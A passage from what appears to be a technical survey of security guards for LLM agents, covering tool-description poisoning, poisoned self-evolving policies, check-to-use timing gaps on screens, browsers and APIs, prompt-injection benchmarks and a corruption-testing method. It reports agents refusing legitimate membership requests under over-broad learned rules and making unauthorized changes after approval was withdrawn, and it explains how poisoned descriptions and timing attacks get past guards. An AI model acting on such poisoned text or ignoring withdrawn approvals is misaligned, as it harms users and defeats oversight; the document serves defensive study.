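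Moving the root of trust can still be worthwhile, because an agent with a hundred tools from dozens of developers would otherwise depend on every developer. With ContractGuard, it depends on one signed record that few people need to edit, and on the keys that protect it. This also makes the record a more valuable target, as Microsoft's signing key was in 2023. An auditor should ask who holds the keys, who can add a tool, and how the organization would withdraw a bad entry.

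An authentic record can also be wrong. In the RACG benchmark, deleting a file requires an authorization called deletion_approved, and the contracts list the file-reading tool as its source. Reading an email likewise supplies the approval to delete it. Iyer and Babu say that trusted tools set authorizations from verified metadata or an explicit user action, but an agent can read a file without Alice approving anything. If an organization copied these contracts into its reference record, ContractGuard would preserve the mistake.

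Careful labeling reduces such errors. Two people separately labeled the risk level of every tool in the benchmark and used the higher level when they disagreed, because a label that is too high only adds an approval step. Many designs have no comparable safeguard for their rules. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the review assumes an honest policy author and that none addresses mistakes in writing the policy.

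### Poisoned descriptions and policy generators

A policy generator usually reads tool descriptions in ordinary English, which gives an attacker another way to influence the rules. DRIFT's planner works before any tool has run, but it still reads the tool descriptions.

In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 97 AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They say they poisoned about 40% of the tools, though their counts for the four task groups work out to between 44% and 50%. They mostly chose tools that agents rarely use. Each poisoned description contained an instruction to take some other action first, such as sending money to the attacker.

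This attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The tool's description is in the model's context from the start, so it can influence the choice of other tools at every step. A guard that examines only tool outputs won't detect it.

The researchers tested Progent and DRIFT, which derive a task's permissions from the user's request, by adding text written to mislead their policy generators. They compared these guards with simpler defenses and with Tool-Guard, their own defense.

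| Defense | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | User tasks completed under attack, without it | User tasks completed under attack, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request after each step | 39.18% | 43.30% | 50.52% | 57.73% |
| DRIFT | 20.62% | 24.74% | 54.64% | 44.33% |
| Progent | 31.96% | 19.59% | 48.45% | 13.40% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 42.27% | 19.59% | 44.33% | 64.95% |
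| Removing tools irrelevant to the task | 42.27% | 10.31% | 48.45% | 55.67% |
| Tool-Guard | 43.30% | 2.06% | 54.64% | 58.76% |

The rows don't all start from the same attack success rate, so the final rates aren't directly comparable. With DRIFT, four more of the 97 attacks succeeded, which could be chance. Still, neither guard came close to stopping the attack. A plain warning in the system prompt did as well as Progent and let the agent finish far more of its work.

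Progent's weakness fits its design, because its solver can't check the first policy. If a poisoned description leads the generator to treat a bank transfer as a normal part of checking a balance, that policy allows the transfer from the start. On the travel tasks, the attack still succeeded 75% of the time with Progent running.

### How Tool-Guard separates the tools

Tool-Guard starts from the difficulty that a suspicious call doesn't reveal which description caused it. If the agent suddenly proposes a payment, the payment tool is probably innocent and some other tool's description is to blame. Blocking the payment tool would leave Alice unable to pay her rent. Tool-Guard separates it from the other tools instead:

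1. It keeps two lists of tools. At first, one contains every tool and the other, the "influenced" list, is empty.
2. It asks the planning model for the next action from each list separately, so that descriptions in one list can't affect choices from the other.
3. Before a call runs, a language model makes two checks. One is whether the tool fits the task and the steps so far. The other is whether the arguments come from the user's request or from earlier results.
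4. If either check fails, the call doesn't run. Tool-Guard moves the proposed tool to the influenced list and plans again.

In tests that removed the separation and kept only the checks, attack success stayed at 2.06%, but the agent completed only 26.80% of its tasks under attack, compared with 58.76% for the full design. The checks therefore block the attacks, and the separation lets the agent complete more of its tasks during them.

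The separation may also be weaker than described. Shi, Wang and colleagues describe two isolated queries, but the planning prompt in their appendix contains both lists and an instruction to choose from only one. If the experiments used that prompt, the model still received the poisoned descriptions, and the separation relied only on that instruction.

The paper's security analysis assumes that the checking model reads no poisoned descriptions, but the published prompt for the first check includes the description of the tool under review. This matters if an attacker can poison the payment tool itself. The researchers tested this kind of attack with the smaller GPT-4o-mini by poisoning four critical tools and adding a poisoned imitation of the attack's target. The attack success rate was 19.59% without Tool-Guard and stayed in the low single digits with it. When they used automated search to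 optimize the descriptions against the defense, the highest success rate was again 2.06%.

The second check accepts any account number that appeared in an earlier result, so an agent that had read a forged rent notice could pass the check with the attacker's account number. This attack works through a tool's output rather than its description. Tool-Guard wasn't built to stop such attacks, so a deployer would need another defense.

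Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens as an unguarded agent and took about 3.7 times as long. It also blocked a few harmless requests that resembled the attacks, such as one to summarize an article and send the summary to a colleague.

### A policy that learns too broad a lesson

Some guards write new rules from experience. SED (Self-Evolving Defense) reviews what an agent has done. If one model judges the behavior harmful, another writes a rule to prevent it, which SED stores and applies to later tasks. People therefore don't have to anticipate every attack, but the rules are based partly on material that attackers supply.

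In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (November 26, 2026) showed how one attack can turn this against the user. They hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel in content that a Slack agent would read. The agent followed it, and SED correctly classified this as harmful. But the rule SED wrote often treated changes to channel membership as unsafe in general, when the problem was that the request had come from untrusted content.

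With SED in its normal state, an agent running on a Nemotron model completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After the one successful injection, it completed 18 of 50, and it refused at least one legitimate request in all ten runs. Tasks that didn't involve membership were unaffected. The original kind of injection failed in all 60 attempts, so the guard's security had not weakened, and a security test that counted only successful attacks would not have revealed the poisoning.

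SED wrote the rule from a real attack that its judge had classified correctly, so a record of who wrote it wouldn't have revealed the problem. The problem was the unjustified assumption that a rule learned from a true example would cover only similar cases.

One injection was enough, and further ones didn't broaden the rule. Later harmless use raised the success rate to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory. The researchers found no reliable way to corrupt SED more directly. For example, fake reports of harm in tool outputs didn't fool the judge in any of ten attempts.

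The attack works only if the agent follows the first injection. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the injections in these tests, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Some risk remains even with a resistant agent, because the judge sometimes labeled legitimate actions as harmful, including adding an internal colleague. Noor and Jiang observed that such errors can produce overly strict rules without an attacker, but they didn't measure how often this happens.

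### An acceptance test for new rules

The researchers propose testing each new rule before SED stores it:

1. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the kind that the rule might block, such as inviting a colleague or adding several people at once.
2. A program checks whether the rule restricts such actions without considering who asked for them. A language model also judges whether the rule would reject the eight requests.
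3. If the rule is too broad, the model that wrote it narrows it, with at most two attempts.
4. SED stores the narrowed rule if it still detects the original attack and is no longer too broad. If no version passes, SED keeps the narrowest one that still detects the attack.

They compared this with a simpler remedy, in which a person supplies one harmless example alongside the attack when SED writes the rule. The Nemotron baseline here differs from the 36% in the first experiment because it comes from a separate set of runs.

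| Legitimate requests completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| With one matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the acceptance test | 88% | 60% |
| Without the attack | 100% | 100% |

Both remedies helped, and injections still failed in all 60 attempts under each condition. The results don't establish which remedy is better, because a different one did better on each of the two models. A practical advantage of the acceptance test is that nobody has to choose the harmless example by hand. Of the 25 rules it examined in the Nemotron runs, 15 were already narrow enough, it narrowed nine, and one remained too broad.

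In these experiments, the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judged the episodes, wrote the rules and ran the acceptance test. If a rule it writes doesn't account for a legitimate use, the test requests it writes may leave out that use too. An organization could rely less on the model by adding test requests from its own users' past work.

Some refusals continued even when the stored rule correctly exempted requests from the user, because the agent applied the rule too cautiously to anything that resembled the attack. The acceptance test examines a rule's wording, so it can't catch this. Noor and Jiang suggest that future defenses should also check how a new rule changes the agent's behavior before storing it permanently.

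## Checking that values are still true when the action runs

Even a well-tested rule can fail if a fact changes after the guard reads it. Suppose Alice's agent is allowed to email a contractor's quote to the finance office once her manager approves the quote.

| Time | Event | Is the quote still approved? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The guard reads the approval record | Yes |
| 10:00:01 | The guard checks its rule and permits the email | Yes |
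| 10:00:02 | The model starts writing the message | Yes |
| 10:00:07 | The manager notices an error and withdraws her approval | No |
| 10:00:12 | The email goes out | No |

The approval record was accurate and the guard applied its rule correctly, but the email was no longer approved when it went out. The fact changed during the check-to-use gap, the time between checking a fact and acting on it. Security engineers call this problem time of check to time of use, or TOCTOU. A familiar example occurs in file systems, when a program checks a path and an attacker redirects the path to another file before the program opens it.

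The age of the value matters as well as the time of the check. A guard that applies its rule a millisecond before the action can still be wrong if it read the value an hour earlier. CSAgent's missing premise therefore needs a second time. If the guard records its values at time t and the action takes effect at t′, the user needs

PolicySat(P, cvₜ) ⇒ PolicySat(P, cv*ₜ′)

In words, if the recorded values satisfy the policy P, the true values must still satisfy it when the action takes effect.

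### How true values can mislead a guard

Sometimes the agents' own actions make a value out of date. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. The guard reads the total of 9 for both requests and correctly finds that each transfer alone is within the limit. Both transfers run, bringing the total to 11. Because the transfers change different accounts, a system that checks only for conflicting account changes doesn't detect the problem.

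Waiting for a person's approval can extend the time between checking a value and acting on it to hours. If other agents keep spending while a manager reviews a transfer, she may approve it based on an outdated total.

Deployed products have had such flaws. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for flaws since fixed in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval still counted after something it depended on had changed. For example, a user approved a command that ran a script, and the approval remained valid after someone rewrote the script. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the product executed.

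Rashidi describes a related flaw in Claude Code, since patched, that let it run a project's code before the user had decided whether to trust the project. Research on the problem is still thin. Rashidi classed only two of the 39 papers in the review under this heading.

### CSAgent's three update frequencies

Reading every value before every action would close part of the gap, but it takes computing time and drains batteries. Gong and colleagues therefore sort CSAgent's context values into three classes by how often they usually change. The last column below is an inference from the refresh times, not their finding.

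| Class | Typical values | When CSAgent refreshes them | What could change before the next refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | System settings | When it loads an app's rules or switches to that app | A setting that another program, or the agent itself, can edit |
| Warm | Values related to the user's instruction | When the user sends a new instruction | The files, contacts or configuration that the instruction refers to |
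| Hot | Sensor readings, precise times, the agent's history, function parameters | Before each check | Anything that changes between the check and the action |

In Gong and colleagues' evaluation, 80.08% of the values were cold or warm. They report this as evidence of efficiency, since CSAgent can skip most updates. But this also means the guard may reuse those values for several actions without rereading them.

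An attacker gains from an old value only if the change would have made a rule fail, so the 80% of values are not necessarily all exploitable. For example, a rule might permit bulk deletion only while automatic backups are on, and the guard might read that setting only when it loads the app's rules. Anyone who can switch backups off during a long session can then get files deleted without a backup.

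Warm values are often safe to keep, because the words of an instruction don't change until Alice writes again. Facts that the instruction only mentions are riskier, because they can change while the agent is working. For example, if Alice asks her agent to share a report with the project team, somebody may leave the team before the agent shares it.

CSAgent's context analyzer, a language model, assigns the classes during development. It judges each value by its attributes, but an attacker who can edit a setting that rarely changes could still change it at the worst moment. A safer rule would be to refresh a value before every check if an untrusted party can write to it and a change could turn an allowed action into a forbidden one. The inventory of inputs already records both facts.

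### Screens that change while the model reasons

Agents that work through a screen have a long gap between looking at the screen and acting on it because they wait for a model to choose each tap or click. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) notes that this gap can't be shorter than the time the model takes to answer.

In *Mind the Gap*, accepted at the security conference CCS, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) attacked six open-source Android agents. For five of them, they reported the average time between observing the screen and acting, which ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds depending on the agent and the task. The agents assumed that the screen stayed the same in the meantime. Android delivers a tap to whatever is at that position when the tap arrives, and the agents didn't check which app would receive it.

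An app with none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous redirected single actions on all six agents with a 100% success rate. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the agent acted with its own authority and the app didn't need permission to send a text message, for instance.

Attacks that needed several actions were less reliable. Two agents carried out all 15 of the attackers' single-action and multi-action tasks, and the other four carried out between 10 and 14. Confirmation dialogs stopped the attack in 59 of 60 trials, but after the researchers adapted it, the agents accepted between 3 and 10 of every 10 dialogs. Two common precautions made matters worse. Forcing the agent to reason longer widened the gap between checking and acting, and restricting it to certain apps made its reaction to an unexpected screen more predictable. Most of the tests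 used one phone model, so the rates may differ on other devices.

Qian and colleagues didn't test CSAgent, so its resistance is inferred. For screen agents, CSAgent captures the screen's current structure and uses the coordinates of the proposed tap to find which function the tap would trigger. If it does this after the model has finished reasoning, it should detect that the tap would now reach a different app, and that app's policy would probably block the tap. If the screen changed between the capture and the tap, CSAgent could still check the wrong function.

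Web pages also change during the gap, often without an attacker. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. They studied three kinds of change:

- The layout changes, as when a pop-up covers the link the agent meant to click.
- The data changes, as when a ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has decided that it costs less than the user's limit of $600.
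- Something expires, such as a one-time password.

All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change, and seven failed in every case. The other three handled layout changes because they selected page elements by identifier instead of by screen position. They still failed when data changed or something expired, because they pressed the correct button after the reason for pressing it no longer held. Some failures are less serious than others. In two of the real-world cases, the agent only had to report a price that had since changed, and an expired password mainly stops the agent from finishing its task.

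### Gaps between tool calls

An agent that uses APIs can have the same problem between two calls, for instance if somebody else takes a free calendar slot after the agent finds it but before the agent books it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, an earlier paper with the same main title, built TOCTOU-Bench to study such cases. They kept the 66 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls and judged by hand that 56 of these could go wrong if something changed between the calls.

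They tried three defenses:

| Defense | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the user's prompt | A model rephrases the request to discourage checking first and acting later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring tool calls | A model labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a program looks for those pairs | It detected 25% of vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those the agent planned |
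| Fusing tools | One combined tool makes both calls | The average gap in Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Together, the defenses cut the share of executed trajectories (complete records of an agent's run) containing a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the difference is about three tasks. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, so the shorter gap is the more convincing result.

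Fusing the tools removes the model's reasoning from the gap between the check and the action, but another program could still change the data in the remaining 0.07 seconds. The fused tools therefore don't seem to be atomic, meaning that nothing can happen between the check and the action, although Lilienthal and Hong describe them that way. Fusing also takes away the model's chance to read the first result before deciding on the second call.

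### What models do when authority changes

A capable model might recheck the values on its own before it acts. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks in which the prompt permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a condition. The table gives the number of unauthorized changes in 36 runs for four of the five models. It omits the fifth, Claude Fable 5, whose provider refused many of the requests.

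| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, rereading the data would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made 8 unauthorized changes and Sonnet made 9. The stronger models obeyed the rule when told that the facts had changed, but they didn't check often enough on their own. In the browser study, a general prompt to be careful about page updates brought no measurable improvement.

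### Four remedies

A guard can deal with the gap in four main ways, and designers often combine them.

| Remedy | Main cost | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Check again just before acting | Interruptions when something harmless has changed | The moment between the last check and the action |
| Bind the approval to an exact action and object | A new approval whenever a relevant detail changes | Changes in facts that the approval doesn't record |
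| Merge the check and the action into one operation | The service must offer such an operation | Changes in facts that the operation can't read |
| Lock the data that the decision depends on | Other people and programs have to wait | Changes by anyone who doesn't have to respect the lock |

### Checking again just before acting

Jiang and colleagues' defense records changes to a page's structure, text and layout while the model plans. It checks the record immediately before the action, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added the defense to an OpenAI sample agent and ran each of their 14 cases ten times. No case went wrong with the defense, although all of them could without it. It added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

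About 0.13 seconds remain between the last check and the action, because browsers have no operation that checks a page and clicks on it in one step. An attacker who wants to hit this window has to guess when the model will finish. If the planning time is equally likely to be anything from a to b seconds and the window lasts w seconds, the best guess succeeds with probability

w / (b − a)

For planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, the simple model predicts a success rate of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%, per attempt. The researchers' actual rate was much lower, with 2 and 3 successes in two tests of 1,000 attempts each. Even at 0.2% per attempt, a page that could try 1,000 times would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

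The more noticeable problem is unnecessary interruptions. Advertisements and live prices change all the time, so a guard that reacts to every change would stop almost every action on a page with a price that moves every few seconds. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) describes a narrower check for desktop agents, which compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot just before a click. For actions that name an element, it also confirms that the element is still the same one and refuses to substitute another with a similar name. This should cause fewer interruptions, but it can miss a changed price when the button next to it stays the same.

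### Merging the check with the action

Unlike browsers, databases can check a condition as part of a write. For example, a program can send the instruction "mark this snapshot as approved for use, but only if its validation still counts as passed". *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of conditional write with other guards on 16 infrastructure operations in the PostgreSQL database. In each test, a second program changed something just before the agent's write. Some of the changes made the write unsafe, while others, such as an updated audit note, did not.

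| Guard | Unsafe writes | Operations completed safely | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Write only if the record's version number is unchanged | 0% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Write only if the safety conditions hold | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction, which the calling program repeats if the database reports a conflict | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
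| Lock the record, then check and write | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |
| Check permission in a separate service, then write conditionally | 9.1% | 74.4% | 0.32 ms |

Checking a value and then writing in a separate step was no better than not checking, because the researchers placed each change exactly between the two steps. When changes came at random times, the same guard allowed unsafe writes at most 0.2% of the time. It could therefore work well in ordinary use and still fail against someone who can time the change.

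The version check was safe in these tests, but it also blocked 80% of the cases in which the change was harmless or irrelevant. Its safety depends on who supplies the version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the agent had written into its proposal instead of the one the system had recorded, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models had written a wrong number that happened to match the changed record.

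Testing the safety conditions directly avoided needless blocks, but the guard can only test conditions that someone has written down. The researchers tried five other hazards that the rules didn't cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use. The guard let all five through in every trial. The version check stopped three, because they changed the record's version number.

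### Binding approvals to exact actions

An approval is safer if it specifies exactly what it permits, as in CXI, where changing the recipient invalidates the approval. The approval must also be current, and it isn't enough to check each fact separately. Suppose one manager approves version 7 of a quote. The contractor then sends version 8, and a second manager approves it but later withdraws her approval. A guard that checks whether a valid approval exists finds the first manager's. If it then checks whether version 8 is current and was ever approved, that check also passes, even though no valid approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's design, CommitGate, therefore requires a single approval that meets all the conditions, and the service checks it in the same operation that makes the change.

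This is harder if one service stores approvals and another makes the change, as the last row of Zheng and colleagues' table suggests. CommitGate uses a reservation, which is a temporary, single-use permission for one exact action. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation as it writes. This added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds, compared with a direct permission check. However, withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel the reservation. If the reservation lasts 30 seconds and each service's clock may be wrong by up to one second, the action can still run up to 32 seconds after the reservation began.

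If a permission lasts 60 seconds and isn't limited to a single use, an agent working at 20 actions per second could take up to 1,200 actions after somebody withdraws it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an analysis in which Parakhin recommends limiting permissions by number of actions instead of by time, so that a limit of ten allows at most ten actions, however fast the agent works. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes attaching a version number to each permission. When the underlying authority changes, the number goes up and the enforcement point rejects permissions that carry the old one. This works only if the enforcement point can see the current number when the action takes effect.

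### Locking shared data

Locks suit conditions that involve several records, such as the team's budget. If the first transfer locks the total until it has finished, the second has to wait, then reads 10 instead of 9 and fails the check. Zheng and colleagues used a lock to protect a file that another job had started to use. Checking that no job was using the file prevented its deletion when the other job had already registered its use, but not when the two operations overlapped. When both operations had to lock the file's record first, no unsafe deletion occurred in 100 overlapping trials, and the median deletion time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. The other job's software must be changed too, because a program that ignores the lock can still register its use between the check and the deletion.

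Peng and Wu's MasuGate has each tool's developer declare which shared facts the tool's rules and actions depend on. It protects only those facts, so a wrong declaration would leave the relevant fact unprotected. Locking everything would be simpler, but Peng and Wu point out that unrelated actions would then wait for one another, possibly for hours while a person considers an approval. For a slow approval, MasuGate can either reserve part of the budget or check the total again once the person has decided. Reserving keeps the approval usable but ties up money that others may need, while checking again may leave the person's approval unusable.

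None of this helps with facts outside the computer. A guard can't keep Alice walking toward her door, so "user approaching" may become false just after the last check. The best a designer can do is read the sensor as late as possible, keep reading it while the door is unlocked, and lock the door again if Alice turns away.

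## Testing the guard with corrupted inputs and reporting the result

Even if a guard reads its values late, locks them and authenticates their sources, a value may still be false. The direct way to test the effect is to give the guard false values and observe what it permits. Published benchmark scores rarely measure this, because most prompt-injection benchmarks attack the agent and leave the guard's inputs true.

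### What the benchmarks vary and hold fixed

The CSAgent, Progent and DRIFT papers all report results on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user requests and 27 attacker goals, and pairing each request with every goal in its environment gives 629 security tests. By 2026 there were over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The attacker's text goes into marked places, such as the body of an email, and ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's action took place. Testers can vary the request, the goal and the planted text, but the rest of the environment stays as its designers wrote it.

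*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 tests. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attacker controls the text of the review but not the reviewer's name or the rating, so a guard that relied on the rating would never be tested with a false one. InjecAgent also assumes that the agent made its first tool call correctly.

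ToolEmu covers a different problem. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes ToolEmu's 144 cases, in which a well-meaning user leaves out something important and the agent may make a harmful assumption. A language model simulates the tools, which include bank accounts and smart locks, and sets up situations likely to make the agent fail. Debenedetti and colleagues object that a prompt injection could fool the simulator as well as the agent.

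| Benchmark | What the tests vary | What they hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Request, attacker's goal, planted text | Data outside the marked places; tool descriptions |
| InjecAgent | Request, attacker's instruction | Other fields of the result; the agent's first call |
| ToolEmu | Missing details, simulated situation | The user's good intentions |
| AutoDojo | Planted text, revised after each round | The user, the agent's software and the defense |
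| DeputyBench | The facts that decide whether a request is authorized | The accuracy of the records that hold those facts |

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses one weakness of these tests, their fixed attack wording. A language model wrote an injection and revised it over six rounds, using only its success rate as feedback. The study tested ten defenses, including three filters that screen tool outputs (PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter). With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, several defenses did much worse than they had against fixed wording.

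| Defense | Attack success, fixed wording | Attack success, adaptive wording |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Adapting the wording of injections did not help the AutoDojo attacker against Progent, but that attacker can write only to tool outputs. Fei and colleagues got an attacker's account into Progent's policies through a summary that the harness presented as the user's message. A guard can therefore do well against adaptive injections and still fail when its trusted input is false.

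A low score can also come from the model rather than the guard. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed injections 0.3% of the time with no defense, so any guard added to it would look excellent.

Test results also depend on where testers put the attack text. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical text in either a tool's output or its description and compared 13 models. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was safer in one test was less safe in the other. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through outputs and 74.6% through descriptions, while the rates for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%. The two rates were closer for most models, and testing outputs alone underestimated the higher rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points.

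The user's wording also affects the result. Ma and colleagues found that an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent followed the fixed injection in 87.5% of cases when the request left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for more specific requests. Letting a document choose the action makes it a trusted input in practice, even if the architecture diagram marks it as untrusted.

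### Changing the facts and changing the record

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) comes closer to testing a guard's inputs. It uses pairs of simulated companies that differ only in the fact that decides whether a request is authorized, such as whether a payee has passed verification. The agent has to complete the request in one company and refuse it in the other, so an agent fails if it always refuses.

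The best of 11 model configurations handled both halves correctly in 59.8% of the 100 main tasks. The top two configurations failed in opposite ways. GPT 6.2 Astra explicitly refused or deferred 31.8% of legitimate requests, while Gemini 4 Neon completed 91.7% of them but opened protected records too early in 34.3% of the unauthorized cases. Across all models, 78.3% of violations in the unauthorized companies were premature reads, which a test of only the final payment would have missed.

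Zhao and Lin treat the company's records as trustworthy, so the record always changes when the fact does. A corruption test has to change one without changing the other.

| | Record shows the request as authorized | Record shows it as unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| It is authorized | DeputyBench: the agent should do the work | Corruption test: does the guard block harmless work? |
| It is not authorized | Corruption test: does the guard permit a forbidden action? | DeputyBench: the agent should refuse |

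In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested agents by altering the answers they received from data tools while leaving the source tables intact. For example, a tool might return the right revenue figure with the wrong store's name. Such an answer contains no instruction for an injection filter to detect. On 118 tasks, agents built with three frameworks succeeded 92–99% of the time with true answers, and their success rates fell by 26–39 percentage points with false ones.

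Retrying helped when only the first answer was false. When later answers could also be false, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong result. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that none of 14 models consistently resisted false answers from three tools. Some agents questioned a false value and mentioned the correct one, but still gave the user the false one without a warning. A guard that only compares values is even less protected against false answers, since it can't flag a value that is plausible.

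In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed published defenses, including Progent and DRIFT, and concluded that those for general agents mostly assume tools do what their interfaces describe. An auditor can't expect such a defense's own evaluation to have tested that assumption.

### A corruption test

The test below treats the guard as the thing under examination and removes the agent's judgment from the result.

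1. Write down the forbidden outcome and a piece of code that detects it in the final state. Log protected reads as well as changes.
2. Replace the agent with a program that always proposes the forbidden action. Iyer and Babu made the same worst-case assumption when they tested ContractGuard. If the guard blocks the action, the credit then belongs to the guard and not to a cautious model.
3. Run the guard with true inputs. It should block the forbidden action and permit a similar harmless one. If it doesn't, fix the policy first.
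4. Corrupt one input at a time, at the point where the guard receives it, and log the value that arrived.
5. Corrupt inputs in pairs.
6. Give a tester the guard's design and let them choose the values, the combination and the timing.
7. Put the real agent back and measure how many ordinary tasks it completes.

The log in the fourth step prevents the common error of counting runs in which the corrupted input never reached the agent. In Tao and Yin's experiment, the false answer reached the agent in only 74–86% of runs, depending on the framework, because agents didn't always call the tool that returned it. Tao and Yin used only those runs to calculate how often agents adopted the false answer. A tester who counted every run would credit the defense with stopping attacks that never reached the agent.

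The tests should run in a copy of the system with disposable data. If the guard compares two sources, each source counts as an input, since an attacker may reach both.

A guard that contains a language model needs an additional test, in which the tester changes something that ought to make no difference. Qu and colleagues define this property, which they call judgment integrity, as

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

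where J is the decision, q is the user's request, d is the data, and δ is an addition that doesn't affect the right answer. For example, a sentence praising a file's importance shouldn't change whether a guard regards it as temporary. A guard that only compares a path and a date will pass automatically.

### Twenty tests, 160 pairs and 3,124 combinations

Suppose the temporary-file guard depends on five inputs, and the auditor tries four corruptions of each.

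| Input | False | Outdated | From the wrong object | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's intent | Cleanup, when she asked for a summary | Her previous request | Another user's request | No intent found |
| File's location | A temporary folder, when it is in Documents | Its folder before a move | The location of a shortcut to the file | The lookup fails |
| File's date | 40 days ago, when it is today | The date before the latest edit | The date of a file with the same name | No date |
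| Current time | A month ahead | The time when the session began | Another machine's clock | No time |
| Policy | No minimum age | The version before a correction | Another app's policy | An unreadable file |

This gives 5 × 4 = 20 single tests. There are 10 ways to choose two inputs, and each pair allows 4 × 4 corruptions, so there are 160 pairs. Counting every combination, each input can be true or corrupted in one of four ways. That makes 5⁵ = 3,125 states, and removing the one in which everything is true leaves 3,124. For n inputs with k corruptions each, the numbers are

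- single tests: nk
- pairs: n(n − 1)k² / 2
- all combinations: (k + 1)ⁿ − 1

Testing pairs of corrupted inputs matters because one rule can block an action that another wrongly allows. For example, suppose Alice wrote a contract this morning and saved it in her Documents folder. If only its date is false, the location rule blocks the deletion, and if only its location is false, the age rule blocks it. The guard would pass every test that corrupts just one of these inputs, but it would delete the contract if both were false.

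The choice of test file matters for the same reason. Testing with a recent file in a temporary folder would show the effect of a false date at once, and testing with an old file in Documents would show the effect of a false location. Testing with both of these files as well as the contract triples the counts, to 9,372 for the full set.

At one second per run, 9,372 runs take about two and a half hours. If each run includes the intent extractor and takes a minute, and the auditor repeats it ten times because the model's answers vary, the same set takes 65 days. The number of inputs has an even larger effect. Twelve inputs with four corruptions each have over 244 million combinations, but only 48 of these corrupt a single input and 1,056 corrupt two. Full enumeration therefore suits a deterministic guard with a few inputs and a short list of corruptions, as in the symbolic benchmark that Iyer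 and Babu searched exhaustively. With more inputs, an auditor can test every single corruption and every pair, and leave the larger combinations to the tester who knows the design.

If a deterministic guard passes the test for every combination, the auditor has proved that none of them causes the forbidden action for those test files. The proof can also cover untested values, but the auditor has to confirm in the code that they have the same effect as a tested one. For example, if the code uses a file's age only to check whether it is at least 30 days, a test with a false age of 31 days also covers 3,000 days and every other age above the limit. The proof doesn't cover a sixth input, a corruption missing from the table, or a value that changes between the check and the action.

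If a corrupted input gets past the guard, the guard depends on that input. Whether this is also a vulnerability depends on who can write to the input. For example, setting the clock a month ahead would get this morning's temporary files deleted. If only administrators can set the clock, that finding is less urgent than one about the file's date, which any program running under Alice's account may be able to change.

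### Following attacker-written data to the decision

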